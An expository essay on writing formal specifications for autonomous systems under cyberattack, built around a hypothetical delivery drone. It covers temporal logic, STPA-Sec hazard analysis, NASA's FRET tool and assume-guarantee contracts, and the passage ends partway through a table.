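# Specifying normal and degraded operation of autonomous systems under attack

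## What is specified, and why a list of attacks is not enough

An autonomous system is a machine or program that makes decisions without waiting for a human operator, such as a delivery drone, a driverless car, a warehouse robot or software that carries out a long task unattended. A specification states precisely what such a system may and may not do. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur et al., 2022) points out that every technique for demonstrating that a system deserves trust depends on a specification. Testers, proof tools and programs that monitor the system as it runs all need one to compare its behaviour with.

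Attackers make specifications harder to write. An engineer can list most of the ways a bearing wears out, but nobody can list all the ways an attacker might get into the software, the radio link or the maintenance laptop. Instead of listing attacks, one can specify what the system does in normal operation, what it may do when an attacker controls part of it, and what it must never do.

### An invented drone

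A hypothetical delivery drone carries parcels at 15 m/s along a corridor that extends 30 m to each side of its planned route. It can locate itself either with a satellite positioning receiver or by matching camera images against a stored map of the terrain.

The drone has three modes, that is, ways of operating that its designers defined in advance:

- Nominal delivery. The drone uses both position sources and delivers the parcel. A nominal mode is the way a system operates when all its assumptions hold.
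- Degraded navigation. The drone ignores satellite positioning, steers by the camera and lands within 60 seconds. A degraded mode takes less for granted than the nominal mode and promises less in return.
- Immediate landing. The drone comes down where it is. This is a degraded mode too, with the weakest promise of all.

A mode's assumption is the condition it relies on, and its guarantee is what the system must do while that condition holds. Engineers pair the two in a contract, which a later section covers. The requirement that the drone never leave the corridor is an invariant, a property that must hold at every moment and in every mode, including degraded ones. The customer can tolerate a late parcel, but leaving the corridor could endanger people under the neighbouring flight path, who have not agreed to that risk.

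### Traces and three operators

Checking any of this requires a trace, which is a record of the system's states over time. The drone's trace could be a table with a row for every tenth of a second, giving position, height, speed and mode. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard way to connect traces with requirements. A property is a set of acceptable traces. A system S satisfies a property P if S ⊆ P, which means that every trace the system can produce is acceptable. If the system can produce even one bad trace, however rare, it does not satisfy the property. This strictness is about right for a system under attack, because attackers look for the bad trace, though it can look pedantic when failures happen only by chance.

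Writing out sets of traces by hand is impractical, so engineers describe them with temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. Three operators are enough for nearly everything that follows.

"Always", written □, means that something holds at every moment. If d is the drone's sideways distance from its route in metres, the invariant is □ (d ≤ 30).

"Eventually", written ◇, states that something holds at some later moment: ◇ delivered.

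The operator ◇[0,t] means "within t seconds" and adds a deadline to "eventually". The guarantee for degraded navigation combines it with "always" (□) to state that whenever the drone enters degraded navigation, it lands within 60 seconds: □ (drone enters degraded navigation → ◇[0,60] landed).

The deadline lets someone watching a flight know at 60 seconds whether the requirement has been violated. If the requirement said only "eventually", no observer could ever catch a violation, because the parcel might still arrive tomorrow. Computer scientists call requirements that "nothing bad ever happens" safety properties, and requirements that "something good happens in the end" liveness properties. Sogokon and colleagues warn that industry uses "safety requirement" more loosely, for deadlines, stability and much else.

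The notation cannot express some requirements. If an eavesdropper copies the drone's video stream, the flight itself is unchanged, so checking a single flight trace will not reveal the copying. Secrecy requirements often involve comparing several traces, and requirements of this kind are called hyperproperties. In a simpler example from Sogokon and colleagues, one trace is enough to check whether a robot reached its goal, but checking whether it took the shortest route requires comparing that trace with the other possible ones. What follows covers only the drone's behavior, not the information it leaks.

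### Faults, attacks, and the words that begin with "fail"

*SoK* (Bulusu, 2025), a survey of resilience in systems that join computers to physical machinery, distinguishes between faults, errors and failures. A fault is a deviation in a sensor, an actuator or an internal software signal. An error is the resulting deviation in the system's estimate of its own state. A failure occurs when errors spread far enough to violate a critical invariant. For example, the drone's receiver reports a position 40 m off (fault), the drone's position estimate shifts (error), and the drone corrects its course and flies out of the corridor (failure).

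An attack is then a deliberate attempt to cause faults. A component is compromised once the attacker controls its output. Car engineers use "failure" slightly differently, to mean the end of a component's intended behaviour, so a dead receiver has failed even if the drone keeps flying normally. Bulusu's definition is more useful here because it ties failure to the invariant.

Three more terms describe what a system does after a fault. Le Guernic (2014), in *In my Wish List, an Automated Tool for Fail-Secure Design Analysis*, explains two of them with an electromagnetic lock. When the power is cut, a fail-safe lock opens so that people can get out, while a fail-secure lock stays shut to protect the documents inside. A building can be both, with fail-safe locks on the office doors and fail-secure locks on the safes. More generally, a fail-safe system still meets its safety requirements when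 faults occur, and a fail-secure system still meets its security requirements.

The third term, fail-operational, is used inconsistently. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) reviews the automotive literature and finds that some authors use the term for a system that carries on as normal, and others for one that keeps going just long enough to stop. The paper proposes that a fail-operational system keeps its function at full nominal performance, a fail-degraded system keeps its function at less than nominal performance, and a fail-safe system gives up its function and moves to a defined condition without unreasonable risk.

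The label also depends on which part of the machine it is applied to. Stolte and colleagues describe a steering system with two electric motors. If one motor detects a fault and stops producing torque, that motor is fail-safe. If the other motor is strong enough to steer alone, the steering system as a whole is fail-operational.

Labels such as "fail-safe" and "fail-secure" each hold only for a stated combination of faults. Car designers often assume one fault at a time, but an attacker need not stop at one. As a test case, Le Guernic modelled an encryption device with two encrypting units and a comparator that releases a result only if both units agree. His analysis tool found no single fault that made the device leak, but it found that the device can output its secret key if the comparator and one encrypting unit both fail. An attacker would try to cause that pair of faults, although it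 may be rare enough to ignore as an accident. Le Guernic says explicitly that the two labels describe behaviour under faults, and that resistance to active attackers is a separate subject.

So a specification that must hold under attack also needs an attack model and a trusted base. The attack model defines which parts an attacker may control and what the attacker can do with them, regardless of how the attacker got in. The trusted base is the set of components that must remain uncompromised for the guarantees to hold. In the attack model for the drone in degraded navigation, the attacker controls everything the satellite receiver reports. The trusted base is then the camera and its matching software, the flight controller, the motors, and the code that switches modes.

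### The ways in are open-ended

A list of attacks on drones is easy to start. The survey *AI-driven Intrusion Detection for UAV in Smart Urban Ecosystems* (2026) covers radio jamming, false satellite signals, malware, floods of network traffic, unsigned firmware, open debugging ports at the maintenance depot, and people who pose as the regulator to manipulate an operator. Bulusu adds an attack that plays a tone at the resonant frequency of a drone's gyroscope, which makes the gyroscope misread the drone's rotation and destabilizes the drone. I doubt that many designers had listed this attack beforehand.

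In *Mission (Im)Possible*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) used language-model agents to search PX4 and ArduPilot, two widely used open-source drone autopilots, and confirmed 105 previously unknown logic flaws. Some of them let a drone enter restricted airspace. Another flaw, in PX4, appears when the operator changes the altitude of the drone's home position during a flight. PX4 keeps steering towards the old target height but checks for arrival against the new one, so the drone never registers that it has reached its waypoint and circles there indefinitely. The drone doesn't crash and the operator's command is legitimate, so nothing matches a list of known attacks. Checking a requirement that the drone reach the waypoint within t seconds would reveal the problem, even if its cause were unknown.

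There are far fewer types of effects than causes. Bulusu sorts the effects into three types: wrong values, wrong timing, and a mismatch between the controller's model of the machine and the machine itself. False satellite signals and the gyroscope tone are unrelated methods, but both make a sensor output wrong values.

The argument doesn't need to specify which wrong values the receiver reports. Suppose the drone stays in the corridor for every sequence of positions the receiver could report, including late or missing reports. Then it stays there whether the false positions come from a transmitter on a roof, a doctored update or an attack not yet invented, because each produces one of those sequences. This is the reason to treat a compromised part as able to do anything within its physical limits.

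The limits in that sentence matter. A compromised receiver can report a false position, but it cannot itself move the drone, as compromised motors can. At 15 m/s, a drone that turns sideways from the middle of its corridor is outside in two seconds, and no landing mode will help if the motors do not follow its commands. The trusted base therefore includes the motors but need not include the receiver.

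Assumptions about an attacker can also be too pessimistic. If a designer assumes that the attacker controls everything, no controller will satisfy the specification. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe a similar problem with a warehouse robot whose specification required it never to hit a wall. Software meant to build a controller from this specification reported that none existed, because the assumptions did not rule out walls that move and hit the robot. Such a specification is not realisable, which means that no controller can satisfy it in every environment that the assumptions allow.

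Even with the worst-case treatment, the specification has to describe the environment. *Autonomous Systems* (2018) points out that the effect of a harmful event depends on complex environmental conditions. The same false position may be harmless on a calm day but put the drone over the line in a crosswind, so the specification has to state how much wind it assumes.

### Which monitors can catch an unknown attack

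A monitor is a program that watches a running system for trouble. *Sound and Complete Runtime Security Monitor for Application Software* (Khan, Serpanos and Shrobe, 2016) classifies security monitors by whether they look for matches with bad behaviour or departures from good behaviour. It also classifies them by whether that behaviour is defined by a statistical profile, usually learned from data, or by an explicit model written by a person.

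| Monitor | Can it catch an unknown attack? | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Learned profile of bad behaviour | Sometimes, if the attack resembles earlier ones | False alarms, and little information about the cause |
| Explicit model of bad behaviour (attack signatures) | No | Misses whatever has no signature; gives a clear diagnosis when it does match |
| Learned profile of good behaviour (anomaly detection) | Yes, if the attack makes behaviour unusual | Many false alarms; cannot tell malice from accident or from a merely odd day |
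| Explicit model of good behaviour (a specification) | Yes, if the attack breaks the specification | Someone must write the model, and checking it can slow the system down |

Only the two kinds that look for departures from good behaviour avoid depending on the history of attacks. The choice between them depends largely on false alarms. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that anomaly detection finds unseen attacks better than other methods, but warns that an inaccurate model of normal behaviour causes many false alarms or many misses. An accurate model is hard to get for physical machines. At a 2019 workshop on assured autonomy, John Launchbury observed that the physical world is so noisy that unusual and malicious behaviour are difficult to tell apart (Humphrey, Shrobe and colleagues, *Panel Summaries and Notes*, 2019). For example, a gust and a spoofed signal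 can both move a drone five metres. With an explicit specification, it is enough to check whether the drone is still in the corridor, whatever moved it.

Some evidence from drones suggests that this works. The 2026 survey of drone intrusion detection cites BRIoT, a detector built on written behaviour rules. Its developers tried it on a drone and found that it identified both known and unknown misbehaviour. Written rules still involve a trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks, because a rule about a noisy measurement needs a threshold that somebody has to pick. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) describes an earlier rule-based detector by Mitchell and Chen, who had to adjust its settings to balance the two.

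Khan and colleagues describe a monitor that runs an executable specification alongside the application, as part of a larger defence system called ARMET. They prove that the monitor raises no false alarms and detects every departure from the specification. They also write that it detects every attack, but the proof does not support this. The monitor misses attacks that keep the system within its specification or exploit a requirement nobody wrote down.

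### Does this only move the problem?

Much then depends on how well people write specifications, and their record is mixed. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), the report of the workshop series that began with the 2019 meeting, calls the lack of actionable and unambiguous requirements a significant bottleneck for verification. Its security section defines a secure system as one that behaves as designed and implemented even under attack. By that definition, a system cannot be shown to be secure if nobody has clearly stated its design. The section also explains why a list of attacks is not enough. An attacker needs only one vulnerability while the defender must cover many, attackers adapt old attacks to get around each patch, and nobody can predict every eventuality.

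The same report emphasizes that assurance depends on context. An argument that a system is safe is useful only for the environment, assumptions and threat model it is based on, and whoever makes the argument should state what it does not guarantee.

The designer no longer has to foresee every attack, but now has to know that the flight controller is clean, and an unforeseen attack could reach that too. A sceptic will object that this gains nothing, and is right that the risk now lies in the trusted base. If a doctored update enters through the satellite receiver and spreads to the motors, the 30 m bound is no longer guaranteed, because it assumed that the trusted base was intact.

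But the problem is now smaller, because engineers can test the claim that nothing entering through the receiver can reach the motors, while no one can test the claim that every attack has been thought of. An engineer can trace the wiring, try to send a motor command from the receiver's side, and hire a red team to try harder. Humphrey and colleagues describe a real mistake of the kind such a check would find. Car makers connected the entertainment system to the control system, which made remote maintenance easy but also let flaws in the entertainment system affect the control system. Testers can also check the assumption about the drone's camera by flying the drone over snow, over water and at dusk, or by laying printed terrain on the ground to see whether the matching software accepts it as real.

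Such tests can show that an assumption is false, but not that it is true. Miroslav Pajic argued that the first requirement is a reasonable attack model, and workshop participants conceded in the discussion that followed that validating one is extremely difficult. Howard Shrobe, who co-wrote the monitor paper, added that people usually assume an attacker with a single target, whereas a skilled one attacks several things at once. Launchbury gave the example of Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that let programs read memory they should not have been able to access. Engineers who reasoned about processors at the usual level of abstraction could not see the flaws, which lay below that level. A trusted base can be wrong in the same way if it depends on a false assumption that nobody stated, even when every stated assumption has been checked. Shrobe said that nobody can prove a complex system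 absolutely safe, but that a proof that finding the flaw would take superhuman effort is probably good enough.

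## From unacceptable outcomes to precise requirements

Somebody has to decide that the drone must stay within 30 m of its route and that this matters more than delivering a parcel on time. One method for making such decisions, STPA-Sec, starts from unacceptable outcomes and works backwards to the behaviour that could cause them. It extends Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method associated with the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, from accidents to attacks. STPA treats an accident as a loss of control over a system, so it can find dangers even in a machine whose parts all work as designed.

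### From losses to constraints

Carter, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2017), in *A Systems Approach for Eliciting Mission-Centric Security Requirements*, begin with a guided discussion that they call the War Room. When they tried it on a small reconnaissance drone, the participants were two commanders, two system designers and an analyst who led the session. They agreed on what the mission was for and which outcomes would be unacceptable. The analysis then goes through these steps, which the paper illustrates with an armed drone:

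1. The analysts write down the losses, meaning the outcomes nobody will accept. One loss is the death of friendly troops.
2. They describe the hazardous states that could lead to each loss. Friendly troops inside the target area are a hazard, although they come to no harm unless the drone fires.
3. They list the control actions, which are the commands that one level of the system gives to the level below, and work out when each would be unsafe. A command can be missing when the system needs it, do harm when given, come at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or last too long or stop too soon.
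4. They turn each unsafe case into a constraint. In this example, nobody may give the command to fire while friendly troops are in the target area.

For the delivery drone, one loss is an injury to someone on the ground, and the matching hazard is the drone being outside its corridor. An important control action is the flight controller's command to switch from nominal delivery to degraded navigation.

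| How the switch can be unsafe | What happens | Constraint on the flight controller |
|---|---|---|
| It never comes | The drone follows false satellite positions out of the corridor | Switch if the satellite and camera positions differ by more than 10 m |
| It comes when it does harm | The drone relies on its camera over fresh snow, where map matching fails | If the camera has no good match, land immediately instead |
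| It comes too late | The drone has already drifted to the edge | Switch within 1 second of the disagreement |
| It ends too soon | The drone trusts the satellite receiver again while the attacker is still transmitting | Stay in degraded navigation until landing |

These figures are invented, but they have to fit within the corridor. A drone that follows false positions can drift 10 m before the disagreement triggers a switch. At 15 m/s, it can then cover at most another 15 m during the one second allowed for switching. That leaves 5 m for braking and for errors in the camera's position estimate.

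The analysts must still ask how each unsafe case could come about. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) summarises the two kinds of scenario in the STPA handbook. In the first, the controller gives an unsafe command. For example, a fault might make the drone's camera software copy the satellite position, so the two sources always agree and the flight controller stays in nominal delivery. In the second, the command is right but has no effect. The flight controller might order the switch, but the navigation software has frozen and keeps passing on satellite positions. The second scenario suggests a further constraint, that the drone must land immediately if the navigation software does not confirm the switch.

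### What the method can do without a list of attacks, and what it misses

Each constraint in the table deals with an unsafe command regardless of its cause, so no row names an attack. An engineer can therefore write the constraints before anyone has built the drone.

Designers consider known attacks later, when they decide which parts to protect first. In *MISSION AWARE*, Bakirtzis, Carter and colleagues (2017) analysed a reconnaissance drone and ranked the possible losses. The worst was losing lives or equipment because the drone's information was wrong or missing. Losing the drone hardly mattered, because it was small and carried no sensitive technology. This ranking made the satellite receiver and the camera critical, since pictures are useful only if somebody knows where they were taken. The team then searched public databases of software vulnerabilities for entries that matched the drone's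 parts, and singled out the receiver, the radio and the camera. The ranking would change for a delivery drone with the same hardware, because the worst loss would come from the drone falling on a street, and a missing picture would matter little.

The database search was the weaker half of the exercise, but the constraints don't depend on the two vulnerabilities that the team matched to the satellite receiver. Both were flaws in the Android operating system that would affect the drone only if somebody had misconfigured it.

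STPA-Sec depends on the list of losses. *Cyberphysical Security Through Resiliency* (2020), a later paper on the mission-aware method, assumes that the analysts already have a comprehensive set of unacceptable outcomes. By contrast, Carter and colleagues write that the list of hazards need not be exhaustive, as long as it covers those with a reasonable chance of occurring. That saves effort when failures are accidental, but an attacker can cause a hazard that would almost never occur by chance.

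The list also depends on who writes it. Commanders and designers will think of a lost mission sooner than of a farmer whose barn the drone hits. A much wider group reviewed the findings of *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025), a study of electric aircraft that take off vertically. The reviewers included the UK aviation regulator, air traffic service providers, operators of landing sites, manufacturers and helicopter pilots. More reviewers make an omission less likely, though nobody can show that the list is complete.

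A table of commands can also easily miss the theft of information, because an attacker can copy the drone's video without causing an unsafe command. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) bases the analysis on data flows instead and compares this approach with the original method on a digital car key.

### From a sentence to a formula

The constraints from such an analysis are often still vague. One constraint from Bakirtzis and colleagues requires components to send data to "the appropriate monitors at regular intervals". Nobody can test this without knowing which monitors and which intervals. The delivery drone's designers might likewise write, "If navigation is unreliable, land promptly."

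Structured requirement languages make writers fill in such gaps. They differ in how much they insist on.

EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax, is the lightest of them. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) describes it as five informal templates that cover most high-level requirements. The template for unwanted events is "If [trigger], then the [system] shall [response]." The drone sentence fits it almost unchanged: "If navigation is unreliable, then the drone shall land promptly." It is now clear who must act, but "unreliable" and "promptly" are as vague as before.

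SpeAR, a stricter approach from the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the avionics company Rockwell Collins, gives engineers formal patterns that read roughly like English. The laboratory's *Verification and Validation of Autonomous Systems* (2016) includes a requirement that the pump shall be on and the valve closed while a tank's low-level sensor is off. In SpeAR, this becomes "while (low_sensor == #OFF) :: always (pump_state == #ON and valve_state == #CLOSED)". The laboratory says it applied the patterns to 90% of the requirements for AutoGCAS, a system that steers fighter aircraft away from the ground.

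NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, FRET, translates restricted English into temporal logic automatically. The writer fills in fields, and the tool produces the formula. For the drone, the fields could be:

| Field | What it settles | Drone requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | In which modes the requirement applies | (empty: the whole flight) |
| Condition | What triggers it | upon navigation_unreliable |
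| Component | Which part must comply | flight_controller shall |
| Timing | When the response is due | within 60 seconds |
| Response | What must become true | satisfy landed |

The complete sentence is "Upon navigation_unreliable flight_controller shall within 60 seconds satisfy landed." If u stands for "navigation is unreliable" and X means "at the next time point", FRET's pattern gives:

□ ((¬u ∧ X u) → X ◇[0,60] landed) ∧ (u → ◇[0,60] landed)

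The part before the second ∧ requires the drone to land within 60 seconds whenever navigation changes from reliable to unreliable. The rest covers flights on which navigation is unreliable from the start, so no such change occurs. Someone writing the formula by hand could easily forget this case, and the formula would then not require the drone to land if the attacker started transmitting before take-off.

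Filling in the fields forces the designers to settle several questions that the original sentence left open:

- What does "unreliable" mean? The flight controller can only react to something it can measure, such as a 10 m disagreement between the two position sources.
- When does the clock start? The guarantee for degraded navigation allows 60 seconds from the switch into that mode. The new requirement counts from the disagreement, so a drone that takes one second to switch has only 59 left.
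- Does "if" mean once or continuously? FRET treats "if" like "upon", which triggers the requirement only when the condition becomes true. Suppose the drone lands after 20 seconds and takes off again while navigation is still unreliable. With "upon" it has done its duty. With "whenever", which applies at every moment the condition holds, it must land again.
- Does recovery cancel the landing? In the formula it does not. If the designers changed the response to "landed or navigation reliable", an attacker could stop transmitting for an instant every 50 seconds and keep the drone in the air until its battery ran down.
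- In which mode does the requirement apply? A designer might enter "in nominal_delivery" as the scope, since that is where the trouble starts. FRET enforces such a requirement only while the drone is in nominal delivery, so the duty to land could lapse as soon as the drone switched to degraded navigation.
- How soon is "promptly"? If the writer leaves the timing field empty, FRET assumes "eventually", which sets no deadline at all. "Immediately" would require the drone to be on the ground at the very moment navigation becomes unreliable. Units matter too: on a trace with ten rows per second, 60 ticks are only 6 seconds.

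Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, faced similar questions when they formalised 146 requirements from a hazard analysis of a robot that helps people get dressed. "Timely" became 5 ticks in one requirement and 30 seconds in another, depending on the situation. One source sentence required tracking, a warning "and/or" an emergency stop, so the team split it into three requirements. Other sentences described the same behaviour, and the final set had 117 distinct requirements. FRET showed where a number was missing, but a specialist in robot-assisted dressing had to supply it from laboratory experience.

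The same specialist translated "a high level of accuracy" in collision detection as a probability of at least 0.9. This allows the robot to miss one potential collision in ten. Even a much higher figure would describe only how often misses happen in ordinary use, not under attack.

Where the probability appears in the sentence also matters. FRET applies it only to the response, once the trigger has occurred. Mavridou and colleagues, who added probabilities to FRET, considered and rejected applying them to the whole requirement, which could then hold with high probability merely because its trigger is rare. For example, if an attack occurs on one flight in a thousand, a drone that never responds to attacks still satisfies "if attacked, land" on 99.9% of flights.

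FRET cannot express every requirement. Mavridou and colleagues tried it on 391 requirements, nearly all of them probabilistic, from the literature, public collections and an aerospace company, and could express 334. Most of the other 57 needed forms of timing that FRET lacks, such as an event between 0.5 and 2 seconds from now. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) notes that FRET also does not support first-order temporal logic, which can make statements about every object of a given type. The drone's designers therefore could not directly write that it must keep its distance from every other aircraft, however many there are.

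Only 14 of the 334 requirements that FRET could express named a mode, but 7 of those 14 came from a set of 21 that the aerospace company supplied for an aircraft landing system. The company's engineers were surprised that the literature mentions modes so seldom. Published requirements may therefore be a poor guide to how well these languages handle modes, including degraded ones.

### Rules written for people

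Drivers and pilots already have written rules, but these are difficult to reuse as specifications. Abeywickrama and colleagues show why with Rule 163 of the UK Highway Code, which tells a driver who has overtaken to return to the left "as soon as you can" without cutting in. A learner finds out from an instructor how much space that means, but a driverless car needs a distance, which probably depends on both cars' speeds, the road surface and how hard the other driver might brake. Another passage tells drivers not to pull out in a way that makes someone else slow down. Whether a car complies depends on what the other driver does, so the specification has to include assumptions about other people's driving.

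Aviation has the same problem on a larger scale. Sogokon and colleagues describe an attempt to check a drone's control system against the British Rules of the Air, which run to about 15,000 words. The researchers formalised three short passages. One requires two aircraft approaching head-on, with a danger of collision, to each turn right. Even this rule needs a definition of "danger of collision". Other rules refer to what a pilot of a certain skill could do, and the researchers consider those impossible to formalise at present.

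People also fill in missing facts without noticing. For example, the warehouse robot's specification became realisable once the engineers added the assumption that walls cannot move, which any human worker would take for granted.

Abeywickrama and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a specification can be incomplete. It can leave out detail on purpose, as the drone's corridor requirement leaves out the colour of the parcel. Without such abstraction, nobody could analyse a complicated system. It can also fail to represent the system faithfully enough for its purpose, as when the robot's specification omitted walls. How much this second kind matters depends on what the specification is for. A rough draft is enough to start a discussion and find ambiguities with little effort. In a proof, a missing fact can make the tool report a problem that doesn't exist or miss a real one. The paper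 mentions an infusion pump for which engineers had to write a much more complex specification to eliminate one false report.

Engineers make this kind of repair by adding an assumption that the analysis needs, and the easiest assumptions to add are those that everybody takes for granted. An attacker may be able to violate them. For example, the assumption that obstacles stay in place holds for walls, but somebody can push a tall shelf into the robot's path.

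### Translation by language models

Large language models can draft formal requirements from ordinary English, which would save specialists much time. Mavridou and colleagues report that in one of their projects, the results were significantly more accurate when the requirements were translated first into FRET's restricted English and then into temporal logic, rather than in one step. They give no dataset, accuracy figure or breakdown of errors, so the reliability of this finding is hard to judge. They also cite a 2025 study by Macedo and colleagues in which intermediate steps improved translation between programming languages by 18–43%, but this improvement may not carry over to temporal logic.

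The two-step route is still useful in practice because any mistake by the language model appears in a sentence that people can check. FRET turns that sentence into a formula by looking up a stored pattern, so the same sentence always produces the same formula. An engineer who knows the drone can read "upon navigation_unreliable … within 60 seconds" and object to it, whereas few engineers would spot a missing clause in the formula.

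The drone example suggests that a useful test of such models would include sentences in which a small mistake changes the behaviour: a condition that is already true at the start, an "if" that should be a "whenever", or a deadline that the writer only implied. Scoring the models only on valid syntax would miss these mistakes.

### Precise and still wrong

A formula can be clear and still describe the wrong behaviour. If "landed" means that the drone's height is zero, a drone that crashes satisfies the requirement to land. In a real example from Chakraborty and colleagues, one requirement was that the robot listen for the user's speech while playing audio, and another was that it stop the audio when the user spoke. Both were translated into the same formula, which required the robot to stop the audio once it had detected speech. The formula omitted the requirement to listen, so a robot with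 its microphone switched off would comply.

FRET offers some help with this. *Monitoring ROS2* (2022) describes a simulator and written explanations of what each requirement means. *Why just FRET when you can Refactor* (2022) describes diagrams that show when a requirement applies, what triggers it and what ends it. The drone's designers would still have to think of entering a trace in which the drone falls to the ground to see that the requirement accepts it. They could then redefine "landed" to require a gentle touchdown.

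Review by people who know the application catches other mistakes, but it takes time. Chakraborty and colleagues spent about 10 hours over ten weeks clarifying requirements with their specialist, or roughly four minutes for each of the 146. Mavridou and colleagues spent about 30 hours with their industrial partner on 21 requirements, nearly an hour and a half each. Part of the difference may be that most requirements in the second set were probabilistic. The dressing team also linked every formal requirement to the hazard it came from, so a reviewer checking "stop the audio" can see that the original intent was for the robot to listen.

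The translation can also be wrong, even when specialists design it. Mavridou and colleagues tested all 560 of FRET's patterns on more than 7,000 randomly generated models and compared each result with an independently calculated answer. They found a mistake in their early formulas for requirements that apply within a mode. The formulas demanded the right behaviour only if the mode eventually ended. A drone that an attacker kept in degraded navigation forever could therefore have violated every requirement for that mode and still satisfied the formulas. The faulty formula looked almost the same as the correct one, and the developers say a manual inspection could easily have missed the mistake.

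Testing of this kind checks that the formula matches the sentence. It cannot show whether the sentence is what the designers wanted or whether any requirements are missing. FRET can also check whether a set of requirements is realisable, but a realisable set can still be incomplete. For example, a drone that never takes off satisfies both "stay in the corridor" and "land within 60 seconds". Only the people who listed the losses can identify the missing requirement to deliver parcels.

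## Tying each guarantee to its assumptions

Every guarantee depends on conditions. For example, no drone can stay within 30 m of its route in a hurricane, or after someone cuts power to its motors. An assume-guarantee contract lists each guarantee with the conditions it depends on.

*Compositional Set Invariance in Network Systems with Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2018) formally defines a contract as a pair of formulas, an assumption A and a guarantee G. A system S meets the contract if S ∩ A ⊆ G, meaning that every trace the system can produce under the assumption also satisfies the guarantee. The drone's first contract could pair the assumption "both position sources are always within 2 m of the truth" with the guarantee "the drone always stays in the corridor". The drone could then leave the corridor without violating the contract on any flight where a position source is off by more than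 2 m, which the plain requirement S ⊆ G would not allow.

### How an attacker can void a contract

Requiring S ∩ A ⊆ G means requiring that the implication A → G hold on every trace in S. An implication is true whenever its first part is false. Suppose an attacker makes the satellite receiver report a position 40 m off for a tenth of a second. The assumption A is now false for this flight, so A → G is true and the drone meets its contract whatever it does next, even if it lands on a motorway.

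*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers et al., 2014) illustrates the defect with a flight control system that assumes fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 100 arrive, a controller that stops serving all planes still satisfies the specification. Ignoring the extra plane or responding a little more slowly would be far better, but the implication treats all these responses as equally correct.

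Designers may accept that a guarantee lapses when its assumptions fail, if those failures are only accidental. But an attacker can look for the assumption that is easiest to break, and breaking it removes every guarantee that depends on it.

A controller can also break an assumption by its own actions. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises to win a match if no players get injured, then injures one of them. If the drone's contract assumes satellite reception, a controller could fly the drone under a bridge, where it loses reception and the guarantee no longer applies. This can happen without an attacker if the controller was generated by a program that searches for any behaviour satisfying the formula.

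### GR(1) and the same defect

Such programs exist. Reactive synthesis is the automatic construction of a controller from a temporal-logic specification. For unrestricted temporal logic, the computing time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the specification, so many tools accept only a restricted form called GR(1), short for Generalized Reactivity of rank 1. *Spectra* (2019), which presents a specification language based on GR(1), lists three kinds of statement that a specification may contain, as assumptions about the environment or as guarantees by the system:

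- Initial conditions, which hold at the first moment. The drone starts at its depot.
- Step conditions, which hold at every moment and may link one moment to the next. The reported position never moves more than 2 m in a tenth of a second (at 15 m/s the drone itself covers 1.5 m).
- Recurring conditions, which come true again and again without end. The camera keeps finding matches with the map, and the drone keeps returning to the depot.

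The complete specification has the form

(A_initial ∧ □ A_step ∧ □◇ A_recurring) → (G_initial ∧ □ G_step ∧ □◇ G_recurring)

where □◇, "always eventually", expresses the recurring conditions. A specification can contain several conditions of each kind.

The synthesis tool treats this formula as a game between the environment and the system. As *INPROVF* (2025) explains, the two take turns, the step conditions define the legal moves, and the recurring conditions determine who wins. For the drone, the environment chooses the sensor readings and the system chooses the commands. If the system can win against every legal sequence of readings, the specification is realisable, and the tool extracts a controller from the winning strategy.

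Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026) write in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* that the restriction makes synthesis possible in polynomial time. That time is polynomial in the number of states in the game. Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues point out in *Robustness in the Presence of Liveness* that this number grows exponentially as designers add assumptions and guarantees.

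The restriction leaves the implication in the middle unchanged. Two consecutive moments are enough to break a step condition. If the satellite position jumps 40 m between one tenth of a second and the next, the drone's assumption has failed, and the specification requires nothing more of the synthesised controller for the rest of the flight. Georgescu and colleagues show the same effect with an arbiter, a circuit that decides which of two devices may use a shared connection. Its specification assumes that nobody ever locks the connection. If somebody locks it at the first moment, the arbiter no longer has to answer either device, even after the lock is gone. The controller might still behave sensibly, but the specification does not ensure it.

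GR(1) tools interpret the implication somewhat more strictly than ordinary logic does. The system must keep its step guarantees for at least as long as the environment keeps its step assumptions. This prevents some of the cheating that Bloem and colleagues describe in their 2014 paper. In one example, a user must keep making requests but may not repeat a request before it has been granted. An arbiter that grants nothing makes it impossible for the user to obey both rules. The stricter reading rules this out if each grant is due at the next step, because the arbiter then breaks its guarantee first. If the grant is only due "eventually", the arbiter can still cheat this way. The drone under the bridge also satisfies the stricter reading, since it stays in its corridor until reception fails.

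### A ladder of contracts

"Rank 1" means that the specification contains one implication. The remedy is to write several, so that when an attacker breaks the assumption of one, another still applies:

(H1 → G1) ∧ (H2 → G2) ∧ (H3 → G3)

Prabhu, Ray and Ray (2024) recommend contracts of this kind in *Formal Specifications for Resilient CPS Design*. The three computer scientists at Colorado State University were responding to a US government request for ideas on the resilience of cyber-physical systems, which join computers to physical machinery. In their example, a component guarantees behaviour G1 under the normal hypotheses H1 and behaviour G2 under H2, where an attack has increased network delays. Their paper is a short research agenda with no tool or experiment, but it states clearly that a specification should name its degraded modes. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) had already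 provided the underlying mathematics, representing each component by a set of contracts rather than a single one.

The contracts form a ladder if each has a weaker hypothesis and a weaker guarantee than the one above it. A designer also keeps at least one invariant on every rung. All three contracts in the drone's ladder assume that the motors, the flight controller and a separate height sensor work and that the wind stays below a stated limit.

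| Rung | Hypothesis | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
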